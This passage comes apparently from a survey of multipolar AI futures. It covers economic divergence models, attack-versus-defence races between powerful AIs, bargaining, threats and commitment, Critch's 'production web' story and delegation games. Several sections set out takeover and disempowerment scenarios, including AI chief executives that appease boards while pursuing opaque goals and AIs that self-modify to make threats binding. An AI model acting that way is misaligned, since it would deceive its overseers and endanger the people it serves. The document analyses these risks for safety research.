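The growth models above treat the economy as a single quantity. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, separates the advantages a leading bloc may have over a following one: the quality of its AI technology (Δx), how widely it has deployed that technology (Δz), its AI hardware (Δh) and its other capital. Each advantage is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means the two blocs are equal.

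The leader begins with a head start that fades after 3 to 24 months. If hardware is plentiful, the technology and deployment gaps then follow

dΔx/dt = λₓΔx + βΔz

dΔz/dt = ρΔx + λ_zΔz

A negative λ means that a gap tends to close as the follower imitates and catches up. A value of −0.14, for instance, halves a gap in about five years. A positive λₓ means that better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can. The other two terms link the gaps. Using AI widely teaches the leader how to improve it (β), and better AI is worth using more widely (ρ). Both gaps close only if

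λₓ + λ_z < 0 and λₓλ_z > βρ

Suppose both λs are −0.2, so that each gap would halve in three and a half years if the other didn't exist. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than the λs' product of 0.04, and the follower catches up. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, and the gaps eventually grow by about 10 percent a year. A lead can therefore become permanent even though technology spreads and AI does not improve itself. The size of the head start appears in neither condition, so it affects how large the gaps are after 20 years but not whether they close.

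Scarce hardware slows the leader down, since it cannot run more AI than it has chips for. But the leader is also richer and can buy more chips. With fast investment, the gaps widen if

βμ > λₓ(λ_h + μ)

where λ_h is the rate at which a hardware gap closes by itself and μ measures how strongly extra income speeds up the leader's hardware growth. If both λs are again −0.2 and β is 0.5, the threshold for μ is about 0.057. On Sytsma's scale, this corresponds to spending nearly 6 percent of national output on AI infrastructure every year, which is far above present levels but below a wartime mobilisation.

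Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. Depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, 20 to 24 percent of the simulations converged, and 39 to 62 percent produced a hundredfold income gap within 20 years. A gap that large would give the leader 99 percent of the two blocs' combined income. In the rest, the gap was widening slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer.

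These percentages are weak evidence about how likely dominance is, because Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from the range −0.3 to 0.5. It was therefore positive in about five eighths of the runs, and in this model a positive λₓ always leads to divergence. More than half of the remaining runs converged. Self-reinforcing AI progress was present in 96 percent of the runs with a hundredfold gap, and the other 4 percent took longer to reach that gap. Sytsma presents the results as a map of what could happen under wide uncertainty, not as a forecast.

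In some simulations, once the leader was five times richer, the follower responded with a package of measures such as restrictions on chips and supply chains. A medium-strength package prevented the hundredfold gap in 68 percent of runs without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 6 percent of runs with it. The 68 percent figure comes from just 82 runs. Acting earlier helped in both cases, and with self-reinforcing progress it helped more than acting forcefully later.

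The model has only two blocs, so a third party cannot join the weaker one. The follower's ability to catch up also doesn't strengthen as the gap widens. If it did, some gaps that grow without limit would instead level off at a large size. AI in the model is a perfect substitute for human labour and always does what its owners want, although an appendix shows that dominance is still possible if the substitution is imperfect.

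### Attack before defence

A leader does not have to outgrow its rivals if it can disable them. In "The Polarity Problem", the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race between an attack and a defence. The first powerful AI needs a time A to prepare an attack. The second arrives after a lag L and needs a time D to prepare its defence. One agent remains if

A < L + D

If the lag is 60 days, an attack that takes 6 days is ready on day 6, and a defence that takes 3 days is ready on day 63. If the lag is 15 days, the same defence is ready on day 18, 12 days before an attack that takes 30 days. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow for a few days' uncertainty about each number, the probability of a single survivor is almost 100 percent in the first case and about 0.3 percent in the second. The time an AI takes to become powerful makes no difference, because the model assumes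 it is the same for both AIs.

The follower is at a disadvantage even if defence is as quick as attack, because it starts later. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also suspect that defence will be slower, at least in cyberwarfare. An attacker needs only one weakness that the defender has missed. If the defender has repaired 90 percent of a system's weaknesses and an attacker finds ten at random, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one still works. If the defender has repaired 99 percent, the chance falls to about 10 percent. Heavy investment may therefore favour the defender.

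The leader may still decide not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It should attack only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. If it instead values a failed attack at 55, a chance of just over 11 percent is enough. Retaliation and the loss of trade can thus protect a follower that has no complete defence. Uncertainty about who is ahead can also protect the follower, because an AI that may itself be behind has less reason to expect success and more reason to defend itself.

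More rivals make a single winner less likely. If the leader has a 92 percent chance of defeating each rival, and the outcomes are independent, it has a 43 percent chance of defeating all ten. It must also divide its effort among ten attacks, which makes each one slower.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer several powerful AIs to one, partly because if each AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, about 10 percent of a large population would be on humanity's side, provided the AIs are not all copies of one model. Humans might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that humans could become casualties of a long war between AIs, in which case gambling on a single dominant AI might be safer.

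Their preference is awkward to act on. Encouraging more AI projects would shorten the lags between them but make it harder for humanity to agree not to build such systems at all. Better automatic detection and repair of software weaknesses doesn't have this drawback, because it protects humans as well as AIs.

### Why many agents might last

The argument that many agents will remain starts from how developers improve AI systems today. Training a new model takes months, so a developer with a lead of a few months can complete only one or two rounds of improvement before its rivals catch up. Adding chips and power stations takes even longer. Returns also seem to diminish, since each equal reduction in a model's errors requires multiplying the training resources again. If leads between top developers stay as narrow as most recent ones, self-improvement may never put any developer beyond its rivals'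 reach.

This is good evidence against a takeover within days, but weaker evidence against the slower routes. An AI that learned continuously, or improved the software around it without retraining, would not have to wait months. Forethought's feedback loop runs through robots and factories, so it could accelerate growth even if each improvement in intelligence became harder to find.

Coalitions are an obstacle on every route to a single dominant agent. Suppose three agents hold 40, 30 and 30 percent of all resources. The largest can beat either of the others alone, but not both together. In strategy games such as Civilization, a player who gets ahead of computer-controlled opponents usually keeps growing until nobody can stop them. Human opponents anticipate this and join forces, and the game often ends in a standoff between two alliances of nearly equal strength. A coalition of AIs could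 work the same way if its members notice the threat in time and trust one another enough to act together. Without that trust, the leader can defeat them one by one.

Measures that preserve a balance among agents can also protect the bad ones. If every computer system is secure enough to stop a misaligned AI from taking over, an aligned AI cannot use the same methods to remove a misaligned rival. A developer with no hope of winning may reduce the chance of a singleton by staying close behind the leader, but it may have to neglect safety to keep up.

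A forecast based on shares depends heavily on which of these worlds arrives. Wealth and ownership matter only where courts, governments or rivals can make a powerful agent respect them. A singleton could let people keep their property or redistribute all of it, so earlier holdings would count only if its goals gave them weight. Suppose a bloc that is not in the lead has 30 percent of all resources, and the leader has a 40 percent chance of taking everything. If shares otherwise stay the same, the bloc's expected share is 18 percent.

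### Merger by agreement

Many agents can also become one without any of them defeating the others. Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes a world whose advanced cultures have come to share the same values, and AI systems might deliberately reach a similar result by building a common successor and giving it their resources. Suppose two agents hold 70 and 30 percent of all resources, and a war between them would destroy a fifth of the total. If each agent's chance of winning whatever was left equaled its original share, they could expect 56 and 24 percent of the original total from fighting, so both would do better with a merger that preserved their shares.

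Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the AIs in their model cannot make such deals. A follower that makes concessions only strengthens the leader, which would still gain by attacking afterwards. A completed merger removes this problem, because no separate leader is left to break the agreement. The danger comes before completion, when each side must check that the successor has the agreed goals and that the other side has not kept weapons or copies of itself in reserve.

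The successor's goals also need careful wording. A weighted sum of the two agents' goals, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, would not produce a 70–30 split of resources if both agents have linear values measured in units of resources. Each unit spent on the first goal would add 0.7 to the sum and each unit spent on the second only 0.3, so the successor would spend everything on the first. To get what it was promised, the smaller agent would have to insist that the successor's goals include the 70–30 split itself. The world would then have a singleton, but its resources would still serve two value blocs in the original proportions.

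## Bargaining theory: why outcomes need not match shares

Agents that don't conquer one another or merge still have to settle some questions together and make deals about others. How well an agent does depends on its resources, but also on its position among the other agents, what it wants, and how much damage it can cause.

### Voting power

Suppose three agents hold 49, 49 and 2 percent of all resources, and they vote in proportion to their resources on whether to launch an early race to settle other galaxies. No agent has a majority alone, but any two together do, so the agent with 2 percent is as useful to a coalition as either of the others.

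Political scientists measure this kind of influence with voting power indices. The Shapley–Shubik index is based on every order in which agents could join a coalition one at a time. The agent whose arrival creates a majority is pivotal, and an agent's index is the fraction of orders in which it is pivotal. With holdings of 49, 49 and 2 percent, the second agent to join is always pivotal, because any two hold a majority. Each agent comes second in two of the six orders, so each has an index of one third. The Banzhaf index counts how often an agent's departure would turn a winning coalition into a losing one, and divides this by the total for all agents. A coalition of two loses its majority if either member leaves, while the coalition of all three keeps its majority if any one leaves. Each agent therefore accounts for two of the six decisive departures, so its Banzhaf index is also one third.

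These figures can change abruptly. If one large agent buys 2 percentage points from the other, it has 51 percent and wins every vote, and the other two agents have no voting power. If a decision needs two thirds of the votes, the agent with 2 percent has no power and the large agents have half each. A large holder can also have more power than its share. When an agent with 40 percent faces sixty agents with 1 percent each, it is pivotal in 40 of the 61 positions at which it could join, so its Shapley–Shubik index is 66 percent.

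Both indices describe the voting rule and leave out what the agents want. If the two large agents have similar values, they will usually vote together and the small one's vote will rarely matter. If the large agents disagree about everything and the small one's views lie between theirs, it may get its way on almost every vote.

A pivotal agent also cannot count on a large share. Suppose the three vote on how to divide 100 units, and one large agent offers the small one 50 for its support. The other large agent can offer the small one 60 and keep 40. The first large agent can then offer the second 50, which is more than the 40 it would have kept. Whatever deal two agents reach, the third can offer one of them more.

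Votes also don't reflect how much each side cares. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, points out that a majority could ban something it cares little about but a minority values highly. The minority might do much better if it could pay the majority to allow it.

### Trade

Suppose two agents, A and B, hold 50 galaxies each. A gains 1 unit of value from every galaxy it uses, but loses 0.5 for every galaxy where B uses an efficient method that A objects to, perhaps because it causes suffering. B gains 1 from each of its galaxies with the efficient method and 0.95 with a clean one. Without a deal, B uses the efficient method in all its galaxies, so B's total is 50 and A's is 50 − 25 = 25.

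Now A gives B three galaxies, and in return B uses the clean method everywhere. A has 47 galaxies and suffers no harm, so its total rises from 25 to 47. B has 53 galaxies worth 0.95 each, so its total rises from 50 to 50.35. A's share of the galaxies has fallen slightly, but the future is almost twice as good by A's standards.

This works because B loses only 0.05 per galaxy by using the clean method, while A gains 0.5 from each switch. If the clean method gave B less than about 0.67 per galaxy, A could not compensate B and still gain from the deal.

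Agents can also gain by agreeing on how to spend what they have, without transferring anything. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) defines a "moral public good" as something many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. People who care somewhat about such goods, but more about their own pleasures, may all be better off if they agree to fund them together.

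For example, suppose 1,000 people have 1 unit of money each. Each person gets 1 unit of satisfaction from spending it on themselves, and 0.01 from every unit that anyone spends on a campaign to end factory farming. Acting alone, they all spend the money on themselves. If they all agree to pay for the campaign, each gets 10 units of satisfaction instead of 1. The agreement doesn't change anyone's share of resources, but the campaign gets all the money instead of none.

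### Disagreement points and threats

In the galaxy example, B would accept any payment above about 2.6 galaxies, and A would gain from any payment below 25. Economists use bargaining theory to work out where in such a range the two sides might settle.

The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known answer in 1950. It begins with the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if the talks fail. If A would get d_A and B would get d_B, the Nash bargaining solution is the achievable outcome that maximises

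(u_A − d_A)(u_B − d_B)

where u_A and u_B are what the two sides get from the agreement. With A's 25 and B's 50 as the disagreement point, A hands over about 13.8 galaxies. A ends up with a value of 36.2 and B with 60.6. They started with equal shares, but B does much better, because A suffers from what B does without a deal and B does not suffer from what A does.

Nash derived this solution from a few conditions. For example, the outcome should be efficient, and two sides in identical situations should get the same. These conditions make sense for an impartial arbitrator, but real bargainers may not follow them.

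The solution is simpler if both sides value resources linearly and can transfer them freely. If they would have T units in total after an agreement, B gets

(T + d_B − d_A) / 2

Suppose A has 90 units, B has 10, and cooperation would raise the total from 100 to 120. They divide the 20 extra units equally, so B ends up with 20 units, or 17 percent of the total instead of 10 percent.

If B can destroy 60 of A's units while losing 5 of its own, the disagreement point becomes 30 for A and 5 for B. B then gets 47.5 units, or 40 percent of the total, without destroying anything. A cannot do much in return because B has so little to lose. Even if A could destroy B's last 5 units while losing 2 of its own, B would still get 46. In this model, a threat helps the agent making it whenever carrying it out would take more from the victim than from that agent. This explains the demand in Christiano's example,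 where agents with 1 percent of resources threaten to destroy the world unless they get half. Both sides would have nothing if the talks failed, so the formula gives each half.

Paying someone to stop a harmful activity is different from giving in to extortion. Suppose B's harmful method yields 0.90 per galaxy, less than the clean method. B would then choose the clean method anyway, and A would get 50. But if B can commit itself to the harmful method unless A pays, then under Nash's solution A hands over about 11 galaxies to prevent something B never wanted to do. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that in an ordinary trade neither side regrets that the other could make the offer, whereas the victim of a threat may think the world is worse because the threat was possible, whether or not anyone gave in.

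Some theorists object to a bargaining solution that rewards agents for inventing nastier threats. Others reply that agents who care about one another already count harm to the other as a loss to themselves, and that people find such threats ugly partly because they already live under agreements that forbid such threats. Even if the objection is a good reason for agents to adopt different rules, an agent whose opponent rejects those rules is still exposed to the threats.

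### Why capable agents may still fail to agree

Nash's solution assumes that the parties reach an efficient agreement. If they do, nobody carries out a threat or fights a war, because both sides gain by accepting the likely result in advance and avoiding the losses. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, examines why even very capable AI systems might fail to reach such an agreement. It draws on three explanations that the political scientist James Fearon gave for wars between rational states. The parties may be unable to divide what they want, they may have private information, or they may be unable to commit to an agreement.

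Indivisible prizes are the easiest to deal with. Suppose agents A and B both want a territory worth 100 to each of them. A has a 70 percent chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 by fighting, so A can expect 50 from a war and B can expect 10. If they award the territory by a lottery with the same odds, or by running a war simulation they both trust, their expected results are 70 and 30.

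Private information is harder to overcome. Suppose each agent is equally likely to be strong or weak and knows only its own strength. A strong agent beats a weak one 80 percent of the time, and equal agents have even odds, so a strong agent expects to win 65 percent of the time. It will accept no less than 65 minus the cost of fighting, and a weak agent will claim to be strong and demand the same. The two demands fit within 100 only if war would cost each side at least 15. Clifton cites a general theorem that a peaceful settlement exists only if war is costly enough.

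Greater intelligence doesn't necessarily solve this problem, since it can make agents better at bluffing. Letting agents inspect each other's software might help. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. If each player submits a program that can read the other's code, both can safely submit one that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and betrays anything else. But each side must check that the program it has read controls what the other side does.

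Commitment is a particular problem when power is changing quickly. Forethought considers two great powers that each have a 50 percent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser would have 1. If each power values every tenfold increase in resources equally, this gamble is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much rather have 5,000 each. Either would accept any division that gave it more than 100 units, or 1 percent of the total, so the two could agree on almost any split even though their odds of winning are equal.

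The powers also have to make the deal early. Once one side knows it will win, it has little reason to share anything, and no higher authority can make it keep an earlier promise. The powers could agree to grow in step and retaliate against small violations. This works only if each can observe the other's strength, cares enough about the future, and cannot win with a single betrayal. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union helped meet the last condition by restricting defences, so each side remained vulnerable to the other.

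Better ways to make commitments can help with such agreements, but they also make threats more credible. In one of Clifton's examples, a target that gives in loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Once the target has refused, the threatener has no reason to take that loss, so a target that knows this can safely refuse. An AI that could modify itself to guarantee that it carried out its threats would remove this protection.

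Agents may then rush to make such commitments before their rivals do. Clifton compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other has to swerve, but if both do so at once, they crash. Suppose that when only one agent commits, it gains 1 and the other loses 1, that when both commit, each loses 10, and that when neither commits, nobody gains or loses. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each commits 10 percent of the time, so both commit 1 percent of the time. More transparency could let agents notice dangerous commitments before making their own, but it also makes those commitments more useful, because a commitment is more effective when rivals can see it.

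Clifton discusses two partial remedies. An agent could commit to carrying out its threat only if the other side rejects a reasonable split, but this fails if the two sides disagree about what is reasonable. A potential victim could also adopt a surrogate goal, such as keeping a worthless file intact, and make the file slightly easier to threaten than anything that matters. If the threatener believes the goal is real and targets the file, carrying out the threat does no important damage. The victim may still hand over resources to save the file, however, so a surrogate goal protects what the victim values better than it protects the victim's share of resources. Experiments in which AI agents negotiate can show how often agreements fail in practice, but they cannot establish how agents with a far greater ability to commit would behave.

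### The weights in an efficient agreement

Suppose that agents do reach an efficient agreement, meaning that no alternative would be better for one of them without being worse for another. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studies such agreements for two parties who build one machine to act for both, such as two countries that would rather share a powerful AI system than race to build their own. If the machine can choose between plans at random, a plan is efficient exactly when it maximises

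w_A × u_A + w_B × u_B

for some weights that are not negative and add up to 1. Here u_A and u_B are the two parties' expected utilities. The result comes from geometry. On a graph of everything the parties could achieve, the possible outcomes form a shape with no dents, and a straight line can touch any point on its outer edge without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the weights.

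The theorem does not justify using resource shares as the weights. A plan that gives one party a weight of 1 and ignores the other is also efficient, although the other party would never agree to it. The weights depend on the bargain, including the disagreement point and any threats, and they change if someone measures utility in different units.

The weights also do not directly show how much each party will get. In the merger described earlier, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gave everything to one agent because utility was linear. The same weights would give that agent 70 percent if utility were logarithmic, and 84 percent if it were the square root of resources. In the galaxy example, a single pair of weights is consistent with every payment between 2.6 and 25 galaxies, so we cannot predict from the weights which payment the two agents will choose.

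Critch's main result concerns parties with different beliefs. Alice and Bob own a robot that will either cut a cake in half for them to share or give all of it to one of them. Each values half a cake at 20, a whole cake at 30 and no cake at 0. Alice thinks the cake has a 90 percent chance of looking red through the robot's sensors and a 10 percent chance of looking green. Bob thinks the probabilities are reversed.

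Cutting the cake in half gives Alice and Bob 20 each. Suppose they instead tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each now expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan. Any robot with fixed weights gives at least one of them less than 27 by that person's own estimate.

To follow an efficient plan, the robot must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person had given to what the robot observes. If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake looks red, their new weights are in the ratio 0.5 × 0.9 to 0.5 × 0.1, or 9 to 1. Alice's weight is now above two thirds, so she gets the cake. Wealth moves between traders in Blume and Easley's markets by the same rule. An agreement that starts with equal weights may therefore end up serving almost entirely the party that predicts better.

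It is less clear whether this is desirable. If the cake is equally likely to look red or green, Alice and Bob each get an average of only 15 from the bet, less than the 20 they would each get by cutting the cake in half. Their combined value is 30 with the bet and 40 without it, whatever the true probability, so they both like the plan only because at least one of them is wrong about that probability.

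Critch assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees. In practice, Alice might suspect that Bob knows something about the sensors, and offer him some of her weight for that information. The theorem also leaves out what the parties could get without an agreement, and it gives them no incentive to be honest about their beliefs or alternatives.

### How much value can compromise achieve?

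In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people with different values could together produce a future with most of the value possible. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would be this good. They think most people are unlikely to accept the correct moral view and act on it, but that a minority could more realistically do so and trade with everyone else. The minority's share of power could be as small as one in a million.

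A collector who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar can get most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have the money. Moral trade could work the same way if groups want different parts of space, want resources at different times, or have different attitudes to risk. Superintelligent advisers might also find good deals and enforce contracts that nobody could make today.

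Two groups may even be able to use the same resources. Suppose one wants a future full of bliss, the other wants one full of wisdom, and each controls half of the universe. If they keep to their own halves, each gets 50 percent of what it wants. If they instead fill the whole universe with beings who are both very blissful and very wise, and each group rates such beings 90 percent as good as its ideal, each gets 90 percent. Forethought's essay calls such groups resource-compatible.

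Such compromises are less likely if both groups have linear values and each considers only one very specific use of resources best. Similar values can also make trade harder. For example, two people who want to fill the world with temples to different gods have little to offer each other, but either might make a deal with an environmentalist.

How well the minority does then depends on how many other groups have linear values. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if 1 in N people have altruistic preferences, altruists might make up about 10 in N of those with roughly linear preferences of any kind. By that guess, if 1 person in 1,000 is altruistic, altruists would be only about 1 percent of the people competing for distant galaxies. This is much less hopeful than Forethought's toy model, where idealists got half of distant space because their rivals did not outnumber them.

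Threats could undo much of the gain from trade. MacAskill (2025) supposes in *Better Futures* that agents spend 1 percent of all resources on carrying out the worst possible threats. If good and bad things count equally, this reduces the value of the future to 98 percent of what it could be, because those resources produce harm instead of good. If bad things count 100 times as much, the future is worse than nothing. The table shows how the prospects of a mostly great future through trade depend on which moral view is correct.

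| The correct moral view | Some agents carry out threats | Nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
| Value has an upper limit, good can offset bad, and bad does not count much more | Likely | Likely |
| Value has an upper limit, good can offset bad, but bad counts much more | Unlikely | Likely |
| Good has an upper limit, and bad counts separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| Value is linear, and bad does not count much more | Doubtful | Doubtful |
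| Value is linear, and bad counts much more | Unlikely | Doubtful |

People with good values may also lose resources without anyone carrying out a threat, because they may give in to others' threats while refusing to make their own. Laws against blackmail might not solve this, because it is hard to define which threats to ban. For example, someone can extort money by causing distress, but Bob breaks no law if he asks Alice for money and says he will be sad without it, even if his sadness would distress her.

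MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that they have not studied threats in depth, and they do not estimate how common threats would be. MacAskill had previously thought that if humanity survived, the future would achieve, on average, less than 1 percent of its possible value. The arguments about convergence and trade led him to raise this estimate to between 5 and 10 percent. The estimate is a personal judgement, but the change shows how much the possibility of compromise can affect a forecast even when the starting shares are the same.

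The timing of a bargain also matters. Today, many people might settle for goods they can soon have enough of. Once they are very rich, each further thing they want may require as many resources as the last, and they will be much harder to satisfy. A deal made before they become that rich could reserve most of space for people with linear values and still give nearly everyone else what they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse also recommend setting aside the small fraction of resources that would satisfy the least demanding moral views.

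## Harm that no single agent intends

Even if every company, government and household has an AI system that faithfully does what its owner wants, the owners may be unhappy with the result, and some may do worse than their resources would allow. According to bargaining theory, loyal AIs can still threaten or fight one another. Some researchers think that ordinary competition could also ruin everyone, even if nobody makes a threat and people only want their businesses to succeed.

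### The production web

Critch made the best-known version of this argument in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the rest keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times without changing the destination. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else may be easier than keeping one member away from the restaurant.

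Critch's main illustration is his story of "the production web". Competing technology companies sell software that analyses a firm's cash flow, work and internal messages, and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do almost all of their job, and firms that are slow to automate fall behind. The most automated firms, in sectors such as construction, materials and utilities, begin to trade mainly with one another because they negotiate and deliver faster. Some of them can build almost anything with robots, so the group eventually needs nothing from firms outside it. One member then develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, machines replace nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

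People have plenty of cheap goods. But the firms switch to digital currencies that auditors cannot trace, and their boards can no longer tell whether the firms are serving humanity or just appeasing it. Courts are little help, because competition law mostly protects consumers from bad deals, and these consumers are getting good ones. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' goals conflict with human survival, the firms' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms gradually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until no humans are left.

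Critch retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up with the firms, and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract more business, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Critch infers that aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company may not prevent the disaster, because competition will put another in its place. He therefore recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as giving the agents better goals. He also thinks some processes of this kind are useful, such as a market in which organisations compete to find good ways of regulating AI.

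The same reasoning applies to war. Suppose two countries each install a system that answers any attack with total retaliation, and one system malfunctions. It makes little difference whether the system launches the weapons itself or misinforms human officers who have orders to launch them.

The versions explain what Critch means but are not evidence that he is right, since he chose how each one ends. In any of them, for example, shareholders might have asked for their money before it was too late.

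### Would an aligned firm harm its shareholders?

In the discussion that followed, Christiano asked at what point a firm loyal to its shareholders would start using its resources against them. Such a firm would also automate, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as it could. Competition explains why the firms in the story produce and reinvest so much, but not why the eventual proceeds go to something their shareholders don't want. A loyal AI chief executive would explain the situation to the board, and if food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as to supply its factories with electricity. Christiano concluded that the AI systems in the story are misaligned in the ordinary sense. Critch's description supports this conclusion, because the firms' true objectives in it are opaque networks of numbers left over from the early days of the software.

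Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition can reduce it. At first, the AI chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The board then notices that these meetings slow the company down, and tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, perhaps partly because of antitrust law. Christiano argued that an AI that keeps its owners content while drifting away from what they really want is a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent, not a borderline case.

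Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how much it costs to look after humans during the competition. Christiano gave the example of someone who saves 95 percent of their income in an economy where the average is 99 percent, and estimated that their share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, the fall is closer to a third, which strengthens his point. Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting humans is tiny, but thought that groups that ignored human values could gain an important advantage early on.

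Critch suggested that groups that maximise production might cooperate more easily, because it is simpler to agree on maximising production than on safeguarding human values. Christiano asked for a concrete case, because if American and Chinese firms make the same product, for example, a firm that gives its discoveries to foreign competitors should lose to one that sells them. Critch replied that two automated monopolies might charge each other lower prices if both gained. But firms that served their shareholders would do that too, and he did not show why production-maximisers would be better at it.

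Another participant thought that governments would intervene because honest AI advisers would tell their leaders that they were about to die. On this view, the United States, its allies and China, which together produced more than half of world output, were few enough to negotiate and strong enough to force a slowdown. Critch's personal estimates were still 10 percent or more for a race to the bottom that ends in human extinction this century, and at most about 3 percent for a takeover by a single AI.

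Christiano has the stronger argument about the story as written. But he agreed that an aligned system won't necessarily bargain successfully, so loyal AIs could still produce a bad result for all their owners.

### Delegation games

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, made this distinction precise. In a delegation game, each principal hands all its decisions to one AI agent, and the agents then deal with one another. Control is how well each agent acts on its principal's preferences, and cooperation is how well the agents work together. Each depends on alignment and on capability, which gives four measures between 0 and 1:

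- Individual alignment is 1 if an agent has the same preferences as its principal and 0 if it has opposite ones.
- Individual capability is the fraction of its attainable goals that an agent achieves, given what the others do.
- Collective alignment is how similar the agents' preferences are to one another.
- Collective capability is how far the agents manage to avoid the losses that come from each pursuing its own goals.

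Sourbut and colleagues prove that these measures are independent. Whatever values three of them have, the fourth can still be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the game. Perfect individual alignment therefore does not guarantee any level of cooperation.

In one of their examples, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a coast road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car that has it to itself and 3 to each car if both use it. The coast road is worth 2 to a lone car and nothing if both use it. Suppose the passengers value the routes exactly as their cars do. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If one took the coast road instead, they would average 4.

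In other games, competition destroys nearly all of the possible gain. Suppose two agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma get 99 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both betray, while an agent that betrays a cooperator gets 100 and leaves the other with nothing. Both betray and get 1 instead of 99. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can be arbitrarily close to the full difference between the worst and ideal outcomes, even when each agent serves its principal perfectly.

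Even agents with almost identical preferences can fail like this. In the traveller's dilemma, two agents each name a whole number of dollars from 2 to 1,000. Both receive the lower number, but if the numbers differ, the agent that named the lower one gets 2 dollars more and the other gets 2 dollars less. They agree almost completely about which outcomes are good, but each gains by going one dollar below the other. The only equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its own choice alone, is for both to name 2.

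A general theorem puts a limit on how much the principals can lose. Let L be the gap between their average welfare and the best average they could have had. Then

L ≤ (4K/n) Σᵢ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w_max − w₀)] + R

The first term comes from misalignment. IAᵢ is agent i's individual alignment, mᵢ is the strength of its principal's preferences, n is the number of principals, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures preferences. In the square brackets, w_max is the best average the agents could achieve for themselves, w₀ is the average in their worst equilibrium, and w_ε is the worst average that their individual mistakes could lead to. CC is their collective capability, and r converts the agents' units into the principals'. If the agents are perfectly aligned and make no mistakes, only r(1 − CC)(w_max − w₀) and R remain. For the two cars, r is 1, CC and R are 0,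 and the limit is 4 − 3 = 1, which equals the passengers' loss.

R covers differences in scale between agents. Suppose Alice's AI awards 10 points for each unit she gains, and Bob's AI awards 1 point for each unit he gains. Multiplying an agent's scores by ten doesn't change its preferences, so both AIs are perfectly aligned. One plan gives Alice 2 units and Bob 10, and another gives Alice 4 and Bob none. AIs that maximise their total score choose the second plan, which scores 40 points instead of 30 but provides only 4 units instead of 12. The scales act as hidden weights, which need not reflect the resources each person holds.

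Sourbut and colleagues also generated random games with about ten outcomes each and varied one measure at a time, holding the others at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose as each measure increased. Alignment mattered more than capability. They attribute this to how easy it is to coordinate in small games, so the ranking may not hold for an economy. The model also doesn't let principals act for themselves, as a board of directors could by overruling its AI.

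### How owners could lose influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process, in which people keep their property and votes but lose most of the power these now give them. They argue that economies, cultures and states currently serve human interests fairly well, partly because of deliberate acts such as voting, boycotts and strikes. A less visible but perhaps more important reason is that none of these systems can run without human work and thought.

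In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of national output, and about 60 percent of output goes to workers' pay. People can buy things because they earn wages, and they earn wages because somebody needs their work. If AI does the work, people lose the wages they spend. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that let AI decide, and people stop learning skills that AI may soon make useless, which speeds up the shift to AI.

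Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may become richer than they are today, but nearly all economic activity comes to serve purposes unrelated to them. Under absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and many people can't afford necessities even if entertainment is almost free.

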